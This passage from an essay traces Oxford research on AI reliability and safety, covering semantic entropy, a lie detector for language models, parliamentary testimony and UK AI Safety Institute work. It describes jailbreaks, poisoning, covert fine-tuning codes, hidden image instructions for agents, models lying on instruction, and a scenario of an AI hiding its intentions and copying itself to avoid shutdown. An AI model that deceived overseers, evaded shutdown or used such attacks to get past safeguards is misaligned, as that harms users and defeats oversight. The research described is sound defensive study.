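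A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from their claims, along with faulty reasoning and deception, and OATML warned users not to rely too heavily on the method. *Semantic Energy* (2025) later showed how much this exclusion matters, reporting that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all the samples agreed were wrong. Its remedy uses the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities, which requires access to the model's internals.

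Another Oxford group, in the same department as Torr and Osborne, examined the consequences for a system that declines to answer when it is uncertain. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong. These are the AUROC scores on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
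|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy can have a respectable AUROC and still fail to distinguish some wrong answers from right ones. Many of Qwen's answers, some right and some wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them. On biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold for Ministral to allow only a low rate of false answers, but the actual rate stayed well above the target. Combining entropy with the probe usually helped, but not reliably on the hardest medical dataset. The probe also needs labelled examples, which semantic entropy was designed to avoid.

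Long answers have a related weakness. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, although they were almost four times as numerous. Chakrabarti's explanation is that a false claim becomes part of the text the model continues, so the words that follow fit their context well and the model's probabilities no longer reflect the error.

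Language models still often invented facts in 2026. In Chakrabarti's tests, web searches supported 75% of the claims made by the largest Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on one set of questions requiring long factual answers, but only 37% on subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots. Larger models began their answers more accurately, but their error rate rose more steeply towards the end. These open models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose error rates may be quite different. *From Tokens to Semantics*, published in September 2026, still described consistently confident hallucinations as hard to identify.

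### Disagreement without error

Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. Ten different correct answers to "Name a city in Australia" produce the highest possible score. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that scores rose for every method it tested when a question had several valid answers. Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. If someone asks who won the World Cup without giving a year, the model may settle on one year every time, so the score is low even though the question was unclear.

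The grouping step itself causes errors. Farquhar and colleagues described a case in which some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The program put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) treats this as a general fault. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other separates two compatible answers.

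Longer answers contain more details that can differ. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between the length of a model's answers and the number of groups. When every answer is in its own group, the counting version returns the same number for every question. The paper proposed measuring how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting them into groups. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) raised the same objection to strict groups and added that a small sample may miss a plausible meaning.

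Other researchers have used semantic entropy as one part of larger methods. *BEACON* (2026) reported an AUROC of only 0.595 for it on the project's own benchmark, against 0.825 for a detector that combined it with 30 other measurements. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) computed it three times, varying the phrasing of the question, the model's parameters or the random draw. This separates uncertainty due to an unclear question from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, a distinction similar to the one that the 2023 method had dropped.

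### An examination in obstetrics

Gal and Kossen also took part in a clinical test led from Oxford's department of women's health. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o questions from the membership examinations of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o answered each one ten times and was right about half the time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities.

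Three specialists then checked the model's answers to 105 of the questions. When all ten answers fell into one group, the specialists judged the model's answer correct 90% of the time. With two or more groups, the most common answer was correct at most 11% of the time. The AUROC on this subset was 0.97, which is hard to compare with the 0.76 for the full set because the sample was small and a doctor, rather than a computer, marked the answers.

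The specialists also found that the program had grouped the answers entirely correctly for only 30% of the questions. A rough count of groups was evidently useful even when some answers were in the wrong group. For a doctor, the more worrying result is that 10% of the unanimous answers were wrong, even though the method gave them its best score.

### A detector for lies

Semantic entropy will be low if a model has been instructed to give the same false answer every time. Kuhn and colleagues had acknowledged that their method did not protect against deception. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues studied this kind of instructed lying in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). Their co-authors included Gal and three people with links to FHI (Mindermann, Brauner and Evans), who were now studying a model that anyone could use.

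Pacchiardi and colleagues counted a false answer as a lie only if the same model gave the right answer when asked normally. This separates lies from gaps in knowledge without making any claim about the model's intentions. They told GPT-3.5 to lie about questions it could answer. After each answer, true or false, they asked the model the same 48 unrelated yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation between questions so that one reply could not influence the next. Some questions were about lying, some were factual and some had no proper answer, such as "Please pick randomly between yes and no".

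A logistic regression turned the replies into a probability:

$$P(\text{lie})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_i w_i a_i\big)}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model's answer to question *i* was "yes" and 0 if it was "no", and the detector learns the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and the constant *b* from examples. The user doesn't need the correct answer to the original question or access to the model's internals. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless, because GPT-3.5's answer was never "yes".

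| Test of the detector trained on GPT-3.5's instructed lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New topics | above 0.99 |
| Two other models told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Role-play, such as a salesperson hiding a product's faults | 0.76 |
| Agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion | 0.42 |

The last result was worse than chance, but it rose to 0.74 when the detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies. The detector also worked on most of the models that the researchers had trained to lie, though it scored 0.46 on one. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not know why replies to meaningless questions helped the detector across different models.

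Some of their checks suggest that the detector measures a model's tendency to keep lying. Its output correlated strongly with how often the model lied in later replies. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answer with a false one, the detector still predicted honesty. It could also flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so. The detector might therefore miss a model that told one lie and then answered everything else truthfully. The experiments did not cover lies that emerge as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which are closer to the concern about capable agents that Cohen and Osborne had raised.

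### From altered pixels to harmful answers

The Torr Vision Group took a different route to language models, through computer vision. It says it widened its scope because many deep learning techniques from that field apply elsewhere. It now works on language models and vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. This work includes preventing harmful content and stopping attackers from "hijacking" a model.

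Much of the older work on attacks also applies to vision-language models, because an attacker can still use gradients to choose small changes to the pixels of an input image. Arnab, Miksik and Torr concluded from image defences that a test means little unless the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get round it, and this is also true of a filter for dangerous requests. Attacks on language models can transfer from one model to another, as they do between vision networks.

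The definition of success is harder to transfer. Robustness for the beagle photograph meant that the label stayed the same under every alteration up to the limit ε. A computer can measure the change in the pixels exactly and check whether the label is the same. But a vision-language model might describe the original as "a beagle" and the altered version as "a small hound with long ears", and a program has to decide whether these count as the same answer. The grouping step in semantic entropy addresses the same problem.

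Text also has no good equivalent of ε. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning intact. Pixel values lie on a scale, so a verifier can calculate bounds over a whole range of them, but there is no comparable range between two words.

For harmful answers, the requirement would be something like

$$f(x')\notin H\quad\text{for every }x'\in A$$

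where *f*(*x*′) is the model's answer to a request *x*′, *A* contains all the requests an attacker might make and *H* contains all the harmful answers. Nobody can write down either set. An explanation of how a common fraud works helps a bank to train its staff and might also help a fraudster, so the text alone does not settle whether the answer belongs in *H*. In practice, researchers have to rely on human judges or on a second model, and the second model can be wrong or open to attack itself. The Torr Vision Group says it is developing certification methods that guarantee against unsafe behaviour. Any such proof would first need a formal substitute for "unsafe", and would then cover only that substitute.

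### New problems or a larger audience

Language models could have changed the Oxford groups' research in two ways. They might have created safety problems that the groups had not faced before, or they might have made existing work on reliability interesting to many more people. The vocabulary of the papers offers some evidence:

| Work | Use of "safety" and related words |
|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | "safer AI systems", with a citation of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
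| Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2023 | "advancing AI safety" |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2024 | "scalable oversight"; "safety" only in the titles of cited works |
| Kossen and colleagues, 2024 | "safe deployment" |
| Penny-Dimri and colleagues, 2025 preprint | "Safety Risks" in the title and "AI safety" in the abstract |
| Phillips and colleagues, 2026 | "Safe Selective Prediction" in the title |

Semantic entropy fits the view that language models brought a larger audience to existing research. Gal's thesis had already proposed that a model should estimate its uncertainty and pass difficult cases to a person, and semantic entropy does this for text. Gal had also co-written a workshop paper in 2019, well before ChatGPT, on detecting unfamiliar inputs to a translation system. The audience did grow, and it came to include medical readers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*,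 a review written for them, described semantic entropy as ready for use as a "safety gate" in clinical work. That description is too confident, given the evidence on cases where a model's sampled answers all agree but are wrong.

Lie detection and resistance to harmful requests fit the other reading better. Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition of a lie does not apply to an image classifier, which can be wrong but has no separate way of showing that it could have given the right answer. An image classifier also does not give anyone dangerous instructions. These problems required new data and new definitions of failure, even where the researchers kept old tools such as logistic regression and gradients.

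The work with the widest audience did not rely on the "AI safety" label. The *Nature* paper did not use the word "safety" in its text, and the University of Oxford's announcement, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), presented it as an advance in reliability. In that announcement Farquhar, who had earlier written about existential risk, said that the most dangerous failures would come from systems that were confident and systematic. Semantic entropy does not detect such failures. The women's health study had "safety" in its preprint title but not in its journal title, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*. The abstract still mentioned patient safety, a much older medical term.

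## 2021 to 2025: government asks for safety expertise

In 2021, Tim Rudner, a doctoral student in Gal's group, OATML, was explaining robustness to policymakers as a part of AI safety. Rudner was at OATML from 2017 to 2024. Rudner also held a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, according to OATML's *Tim G. J. Rudner*. Rudner and Helen Toner of CSET wrote a series of short briefs, CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* dates the brief on specification to December 2021.

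Rudner and Toner began by pointing out that engineers can show that an aircraft's chance of failure is extremely low, but nobody can do the same for modern machine learning. They sorted the research on this problem into three categories. Robustness keeps a system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance lets its operators analyse and understand it, and specification makes it behave as its designer intended.

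Rudner and Toner's example of a robustness failure, a cat-and-dog classifier that has never seen a fish, resembles Gal's example of the dog website. The same brief is mainly about adversarial examples, for which CSET offered "an artificial intelligence (AI) safety approach". Amodei and colleagues had classed such attacks as a security issue, outside their five problems. Arnab, Miksik and Torr's attacks on segmentation networks in 2017 were AI safety research by Rudner and Toner's definition, although their paper did not use the phrase. Another brief in the series covers uncertainty.

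Rudner's choice of words seems to have depended on the reader. Also in 2021, Rudner, Gal and others published a benchmark for detecting diabetic eye disease. Its abstract mentions reliability and "safety-critical" uses but not AI safety. The briefs, by contrast, were for "a policy audience", in CSET's words. They show that an Oxford researcher was writing about AI safety for policymakers by 2021. They are weaker evidence that governments were asking for such work, since CSET belongs to a university and could publish them without a government request.

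### Evidence to both Houses of Parliament

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023). ChatGPT appeared about six weeks later. At the first public hearing, on 25 January 2023, the chair opened the session with questions that ChatGPT had written. The first witnesses were Osborne and Cohen.

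In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Osborne spoke first about harms that were already visible or close: bias, loss of privacy, military uses and labour market disruption. Osborne thought lawmakers should separate the question of which uses to allow from that of how a permitted system should work. The second question included whether an AI should be explainable, withstand attacks and come with performance guarantees. Oxford researchers had studied these as technical problems for years, and Osborne was now suggesting them to MPs as matters for regulation.

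Cohen presented the argument about reward that the two had published in 2022, comparing the agent to a bear that takes its trainer's treats by force. He told the committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". Stephen Metcalfe, an MP on the committee, asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen answered that a system much more intelligent than people would avoid alarming them while they could still do so, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe thought the scenario was unrealistic.

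Another MP, Aaron Bell, compared the fear to the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had stopped worrying about the accelerator after looking at it closely, but that a closer look at these algorithms had not removed the concern. The distinction is fair, but it depends on the six assumptions behind the reward argument, which no one at the hearing examined one by one. Osborne agreed that the "bleak scenario" was realistic. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI 'eliminating the whole human race'* quoted Osborne on "a massive AI arms race" between countries and between companies.

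Cohen proposed rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" rather than a ban on AI. The rules would exempt systems that only predict or that imitate people. Regulators could then avoid defining AI, which had no generally accepted definition, and could judge a design without interpreting the network it produced. The boundary has since become harder to draw because developers turn language models, which begin as predictors of text, into agents by adding tools and further training.

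The House of Lords held its own inquiry, into large language models. Its call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. On 31 October the Torr Vision Group announced its response and linked to "the consensus paper", probably *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Torr, Brauner and Mindermann co-wrote that paper with others including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning. It covered large-scale social harm, malicious use and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Torr had co-written a warning about AI safety in its older sense, a subject absent from his group's papers on segmentation and verification.

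In February 2024 the Lords committee concluded that government policy on AI was too narrowly focused on safety (Research Live, *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords*, 2024). It recommended more attention to the technology's opportunities and to near-term security and social risks.

### A research team inside a ministry

The strongest demand for safety expertise came from ministers. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million AI Foundation Model Taskforce, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier" to mean the most capable models of the day.

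In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. A model that writes software well might make cyberattacks easier, and one that understands biology might help someone make a weapon. People need to measure these abilities before they can manage them. The company that built the model has the best access to it, but also stands to profit from its release. The Taskforce wanted "a neutral third party" to do the technical evaluations so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

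A neutral tester needs staff, access to models and computing power. When Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became chair in June 2023, the ministry had one researcher on frontier AI, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years' combined experience. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised deep access to their models. Government testing was free from a company's commercial interest, but it still relied on the companies' cooperation, and some of the new staff had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft.

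The Taskforce treated safety largely as a matter of national security. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. One partner, ARC Evals, tested whether models could copy themselves and operate on their own, which is closer to Cohen's concern. Car crashes and misread scans, the main examples in Gal's thesis, did not appear in the progress report.

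That report named Gal as Research Director, and he kept his post at Oxford. According to OATML, he founded the Taskforce's Safeguards team. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm, and a team that studies them spends much of its time trying to defeat them.

Cohen had told MPs in January that, for a truly catastrophic failure, "running it through a bunch of tests is not going to help much". His objection is serious for a system that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. It matters less when testing whether a criminal can get dangerous help from a model. A successful attack shows that this is possible, although a failed one proves little, as with the earlier attacks on vision networks.

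The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) later in 2023. An older version of Gal's OATML biography lists him as its Director of Research, and the current one as an expert adviser. In 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials. Gal's papers on attacks appeared under both of the institute's names. Under the classification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the new name arguably fits this part of the institute's work better.

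### Attacking models on purpose

*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, including Gal, is a set of 110 malicious tasks (440 with variations) for agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out multi-step jobs. The tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Earlier tests had mostly measured whether a chatbot would refuse a harmful question. *AgentHarm* also measures whether an agent can still complete the task after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safety measures, because an agent that complies but can no longer complete the task is less dangerous. Leading models often complied with malicious requests even without a jailbreak.

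Gal was also an author of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which reported on a public competition to make 22 agents break their own rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3.3% of the time. That sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

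$$1-(1-0.033)^n$$

which is 29% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, but the result was similar. For most of the forbidden behaviours, nearly all the agents gave way within 10 to 100 queries.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples, and screen those examples for harmful content. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues, including Gal, showed why screening examples one at a time cannot be enough. A model can phrase the same harmless answer in several ways, and an attacker can teach it a code based on the choice of phrasing, using examples that all look innocent. With four phrasings, the choice carries log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits, enough to indicate one of four options in a multiple-choice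 question. The team used this method to get answers to harmful questions through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Gal's group had previously treated such differences in wording as noise, and semantic entropy ignores them.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Open-weight models are harder to protect. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model and train it further, and nobody can recall it. Developers usually train a model on an enormous body of text, which may include dangerous material, and add safeguards afterwards by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Any dangerous knowledge remains in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. Existing safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile training.

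*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tried removing the knowledge from the training data before training began, using biological threats as a test case. The team came from Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and Gal was a senior author. A list of keywords picked out suspect documents, and a machine learning classifier then identified the high-risk ones. A keyword search takes little enough computation to run on a whole training set, but it can't distinguish a laboratory method from a news story about the same virus. The filtering removed about 8% to 9% of the data, according to *Open-source AI safety* (2025), an account from Christ Church, the Oxford college where Gal teaches.

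O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and compared them. Training from scratch is expensive, but it was the only way to be sure that a model had never been exposed to the removed documents.

In the main test, the researchers attacked the filtered models by training them further on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology, bioweapons and viral vectors. Christ Church reports that the models withstood 10,000 training steps and more than 300 million tokens of this material, which made filtering over ten times as effective as the best previous methods. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tests of common-sense reasoning and scientific knowledge.

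The dog website from Gal's thesis helps explain the result. Suppose its owner wants to stop people using the classifier to identify poodles. If the owner only blocks the answer "poodle" in a finished classifier, it can still recognise the breed, and a user who can edit the program will soon restore the answer. If the training set never contained a poodle, that user has to find poodle pictures and train the classifier to recognise them. In 2016 Gal treated a gap in the training data as a danger that the model should report, whereas *Deep Ignorance* created such a gap on purpose. The danger remains, because a model with no knowledge of virology may still write a fluent but wrong answer about it.

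Filtering's most important limit is that it only affects what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied alongside the question, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who has the right papers can paste them in. The researchers therefore recommended combining filtering with other defences.

The tests also measured the ability to make a weapon only indirectly, through "biothreat proxy knowledge". The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. Resistance to 300 million tokens is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who has ten times as many. The method cannot fix a model that has already been released, and it does not prevent fraud or harassment, which require no rare knowledge.

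*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, another paper by Gal and researchers at AISI, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents were designed to plant a particular behaviour, and learning a body of science probably takes far more text. But the result is a reason not to assume that a small amount of text that gets past a filter is harmless just because the training set is huge.

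Filtering may also have a drawback that the standard tests would miss. Biological knowledge is often useful for both defence and attack, so a vaccine researcher might want the documents that the filter removed. Gal had co-written a paper on forecasting which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, with the aim of improving vaccines and preparing for pandemics. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, whose authors include Gal and Torr, made a similar point about removing knowledge from a model after training. It added that a model might combine harmless information into something harmful, which no filter for dangerous documents would catch.

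### Gal's papers before and after the appointment

If government demand changed the research, the topics of Gal's papers should differ before and after the September 2023 appointment. OATML lists the papers roughly from newest to oldest, and *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which came out that month, is a convenient dividing line.

| Part of Gal's publication list | Papers | On attacks, misuse or safeguards |
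|---|---|---|
| Above the lie-detection paper | 28 | 7 |
| The lie-detection paper and the 29 below it, back to about 2022 | 30 | 0 |

The division is rough, because a paper can appear a year or more after the work began. The list also understates the change, because OATML's *AI safety and AI for Good* includes four more of Gal's papers on attacks and security, among them the one about 250 documents, which brings the total to eleven. The most common subjects in the earlier group were proteins, causal inference, active learning and Bayesian methods.

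Gal also continued to pursue his older interests. The newer papers include work on exoplanets, electron microscopy and new materials, a Bayesian method for measuring uncertainty, and the studies of semantic entropy. The group had also done some earlier work that considered attackers. Gal's 2017 lecture slides discussed adversarial examples, and Farquhar contributed to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report with several authors from FHI. But Gal now began regularly publishing experiments about people who want harmful help from a model.

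Some of this could have happened without government, since researchers in many countries took up such attacks once chatbots were widespread. But Xander Davies of AISI is an author of eight of the eleven papers, including *AgentHarm* and *Deep Ignorance*, so most of the new work came through the institute's people. An exception is *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, which Gal wrote with Torr and three others. They altered the pixels in part of an image, such as a desktop background, so that an agent looking at a screenshot would take a harmful action. This work builds directly on the attacks on street scenes and could easily have happened without the Taskforce. The Torr Vision Group now includes red teaming, guardrails and security among its topics, and its home page lists no government post for Torr.

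A rival explanation is that the government hired people who already described their work as AI safety. The dates support this as far as the label goes. Gal had used the term for about six years when he joined the Taskforce, and Osborne and Cohen had published their warning before they gave evidence. The Taskforce also recruited from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both dedicated to the subject. Mindermann, who had been at FHI before studying under Gal, later led the scientific side of the first International AI Safety Report, which 33 countries and intergovernmental bodies supported, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

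The official reasons for choosing Gal were different, though. The Frontier AI Taskforce called him "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning" and did not mention safety research, but it described David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who joined at the same time, as working on deep learning and alignment. Christ Church's announcement, *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, cited his work on Bayesian deep learning. Announcements rarely give every reason for an appointment, so the safety label may still have helped. But if the government had merely found someone already doing the work it wanted, the subjects of his papers should have stayed much the same afterwards. Instead, they came to include one that was missing from his previous 30 papers.

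## 2015 to 2026: who paid, and when

By the time Gal took up his government post in 2023, philanthropists who feared advanced AI had been funding work at Oxford for eight years. Most of the early money went to FHI, and a little went to individual students. The first published grants from these philanthropists to Gal's and Torr's groups date from about 2026. This timing counts against the idea that researchers adopted the term "AI safety" for the money, unless they expected grants later.

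### Grants to FHI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity based in Boston, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk committed $10 million. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, FLI chose 37 teams that year from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. FLI also recommended $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. FHI's share of that was probably less than the full amount, because the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* describes the centre as joint with Cambridge.

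FLI also funded a project by Owain Evans, who joined FHI the same year, on algorithms that learn what people want from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people always act in their own best interests. If someone put off a dental appointment for months, such an algorithm might infer that the person didn't care about healthy teeth. Evans wanted to allow for procrastination, impulse and bad planning.

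Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger donor. It announced a grant that exceeded FHI's annual budget of about £1 million (Open Philanthropy, 2017). FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into reserves and spend the rest on junior staff.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI | $1,500,000 | The joint Oxford–Cambridge centre |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 | General support |
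| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13,428,434 over three years | Risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, and "macrostrategy", the study of humanity's long-term prospects |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $939,263 | New doctoral positions |

Part of the 2018 award depended on FHI finding people to hire, and Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of the award by its last update. The largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity and AI governance. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2020 grant, *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*, doesn't name the students or their departments. That grant came too late to pay for the start of Jan Brauner's doctorate in Gal's group in 2019. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling about $20.4 million.

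In 2017 Open Philanthropy called FHI's proficiency in machine learning "somewhat limited" and worried that this would harm the institute's credibility, but it hoped that new hires would help. Campos and Schiff report a similar criticism in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, that only a minority of FHI's members had a background in technical AI research. Open Philanthropy could also have paid Oxford's existing machine learning groups to work on AI safety, but its published grants from those years show no sign that it did.

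### Four doctoral students

Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning around the world. It chose them for "academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning", and for their interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. Four of the fellows in the first three years were at Oxford:

| Fellow | Year | Supervisors | Research at the time | Later |
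|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Andrea Vedaldi | What happens inside neural networks | Taught computer science at Princeton |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Yee Whye Teh and Arnaud Doucet | Methods of inference and optimisation | Became a professor at Toronto |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Gal and Teh | Scaling networks towards trillions of parameters | Co-founded Cohere, which builds language models |
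| Clare Lyle | 2020 | Gal and Kwiatkowska | Why trained networks work on new data | Joined Google DeepMind |

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1,245,000 over five years for seven students, an average of about $178,000 each. Open Philanthropy put the 2019 total at $2,325,000 for eight students. The ten students in the 2020 class shared about $2,300,000. According to the University of Oxford's *Clare Lyle named as Open Phil AI Fellow*, more than 380 people applied that year, and Lyle was the only winner at a British university.

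The fellowship let its students decide which research was most valuable, and none of the four short descriptions of their work used the word "safety". Gomez's project aimed to make networks larger, which serves their capabilities at least as much as their safety. In the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, Fong spoke of the risks of AI, but the examples were systems that reflect human biases and a lack of diversity among the people who build them. Oxford students could evidently receive money from a funder worried about advanced AI without adopting the funder's vocabulary.

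The fellowship was connected to FHI through Daniel Dewey, who handled the 2018 and 2019 awards for Open Philanthropy and was one of the technical researchers FHI had hired by 2012. Closeness to FHI and philanthropic money are therefore not entirely separate explanations.

### Grants to the machine learning groups

The groups' main published awards before 2025 came from British public funds. In 2019 Gal became one of the first five Turing AI Fellows. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* describes a £46 million scheme to attract and keep AI researchers. According to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*, Gal planned to turn real industrial problems into public challenges, so that researchers competing on them would produce safer and more robust tools. The diabetic eye disease benchmark that Rudner, Gal and others published in 2021 is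 this sort of task.

Torr's Turing fellowship followed in October 2021. The University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships* gives fraud detection and self-driving cars as uses of the networks he hoped to make more reliable, and the university's *Professor Philip Torr named by UKRI as one of five Turing AI* mentions "malicious interference". The project's title included the words "robust" and "trustworthy" but not "safety", which Torr evidently didn't need in the title to win £3 million for work on robustness.

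By 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government body, was funding verification as AI safety. Oxford researchers led two of the nine teams in one part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one team uses PRISM, the model checker whose development Kwiatkowska led, to calculate how reliably AI systems handle business processes. The team's leaders, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, spoke of "rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety". The other team wants guarantees for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. AISI had started grants for "systemic" AI safety in 2024, long after the term "AI safety" was in use at Oxford.

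The private awards are more recent. In 2025, Torr won an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* lists AI safety among Torr's interests, but he won the award to build an "AI Historian" that will test competing explanations of why some societies endure, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Philip Torr*. Christian Schroeder de Witt, an early-career fellow in the same department, won his that year for a safety project on how AI agents might pass hidden messages to one another.

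Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has since funded both Gal's group and Torr's. Adel Bibi and Torr are studying images that look ordinary but contain hidden instructions for AI agents. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*, such attacks transfer poorly from one model to another, which for now largely protects the leading commercial systems. The project will try to find out whether the poor transfer is a weakness of present techniques or something more fundamental.

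| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, for five years | Gal | UK government | No individual figure announced | "Democratizing safe and robust AI" |
| October 2021 | Torr | UK government | £3,063,356 | "Robust, Efficient and Trustworthy Learning" |
| 2025 | Torr | Schmidt Sciences | Part of more than $18 million for 28 fellows | An AI system for historians |
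| March 2026 to July 2027 | Lin Li and Gal | Coefficient Giving | $371,000 | Language models that resist manipulative prompts |
| Until June 2027 | Bibi and Torr | Coefficient Giving | Not announced | Hidden attacks on AI agents |

### Attacking a model's internal state

Li and Gal's grant pays for a new version of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it to respond properly. With images, a program can search for the most damaging change to the pixels within a limit ε, but there is no such scale for changes to words.

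Latent adversarial training avoids this difficulty by attacking the model partway through its calculation. A language model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal or "latent" state *h*, and works out its answer from there. A program can adjust those numbers, so it looks for the change δ that achieves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(h+\delta)$$

where *L* is high when the model gives harmful help and low when it refuses. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower *L* at that point.

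The altered state may be one that no prompt can produce. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, and real prompts always make the second twice the first. A harmful prompt produces (1, 2). A search within a distance of 1 might find that the model complies at (1.8, 1.4), but no prompt could produce that state. Training the model to refuse there protects nobody and may make it refuse harmless requests too. The search also never reaches (3, 6), which an unfamiliar attack might produce.

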